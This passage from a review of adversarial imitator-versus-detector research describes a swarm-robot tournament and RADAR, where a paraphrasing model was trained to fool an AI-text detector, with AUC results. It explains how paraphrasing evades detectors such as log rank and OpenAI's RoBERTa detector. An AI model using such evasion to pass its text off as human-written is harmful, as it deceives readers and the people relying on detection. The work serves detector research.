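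A population of 100 imitators competed with a population of 100 detectors. An imitator's score was the share of detectors it fooled. A detector's score was the average of its accuracy on real robots and its accuracy on imitators, so a detector that labeled everything an imitator scored only 50%. After each round, the program made altered copies of the best in each population.

After 1,000 rounds, the best imitators had recovered the four numbers with average errors of 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06. Li and colleagues repeated the process 30 times, then made a swarm from each resulting imitator. All 30 swarms gathered, and none differed significantly from the original in how tightly it gathered. The standard method, which minimises the squared differences between the imitator's speeds and the real robots', failed, and Li and colleagues prove that its best solution is the wrong rule. This supports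 the Caltech organisers' case for testing a model by its behaviour and not just its fit. The swarm was a favourable case, though, because the imitators had the same four-number form as the real robots and so could match them perfectly, which no model of a person can do.

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on 14,641 imitators spread evenly over the possible rules. The detector with the highest score in the competition was usually right only 62% to 80% of the time, while the best detector in the same population was right more than 95% of the time. By then most imitators in the competition were close to the true rule, and the leading detectors had specialised in detecting those. Arifovic and colleagues hoped that a tournament would produce detectors accurate enough to test later models without new human data. The swarm results suggest that organisers should first check such a detector against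 a wide range of imitators, including ones from earlier rounds.

### RADAR

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) applied the approach to AI-written text in *RADAR*, mainly to build a better detector. They began with 160,000 human web texts and had a language model continue the opening of each. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrote the machine texts, and its reward was the probability the detector assigned to the rewrite being human-written. The detector trained on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrased ones. Training alternated between the paraphraser and the detector until the detector stopped improving on a separate set of texts.

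The table gives AUCs averaged over eight language models and four collections of text. Log rank uses how high each word ranks in a language model's list of likely next words, and entropy uses how uncertain the model is about the next word.

| Detector | Original machine text | Paraphrased by RADAR's partner | Paraphrased by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
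| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

The GPT-3.5 column is the most informative because GPT-3.5 was not used in training. RADAR scored 0.857 there, compared with 0.651 for the next best detector. The trade-off was a somewhat lower score on original machine text, where log rank and OpenAI's detector did better. RADAR's lowest AUC on paraphrased text was 0.763, when the human texts were essays by non-native English speakers.

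The training did not make the paraphraser write like a human. RADAR still separated the paraphraser's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.922, which means a TV of at least 0.6. Log rank's AUC of 0.209 also shows a difference, since reversing the labels would raise it to 0.791. Entropy was useless for detecting the original machine text but became a good detector after the paraphrasing. The paraphraser had apparently added new signs of machine writing while removing the ones that RADAR used.

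Hu and colleagues used models that are now very old, but imitators that fit one detector's weaknesses are still a problem. For example, Tommasel and Rodriguez's imitator did better against the detector it trained against than against those in the 2026 Voight-Kampff contest. Alg1 had no training but still suited the detector that judged it at Caltech.
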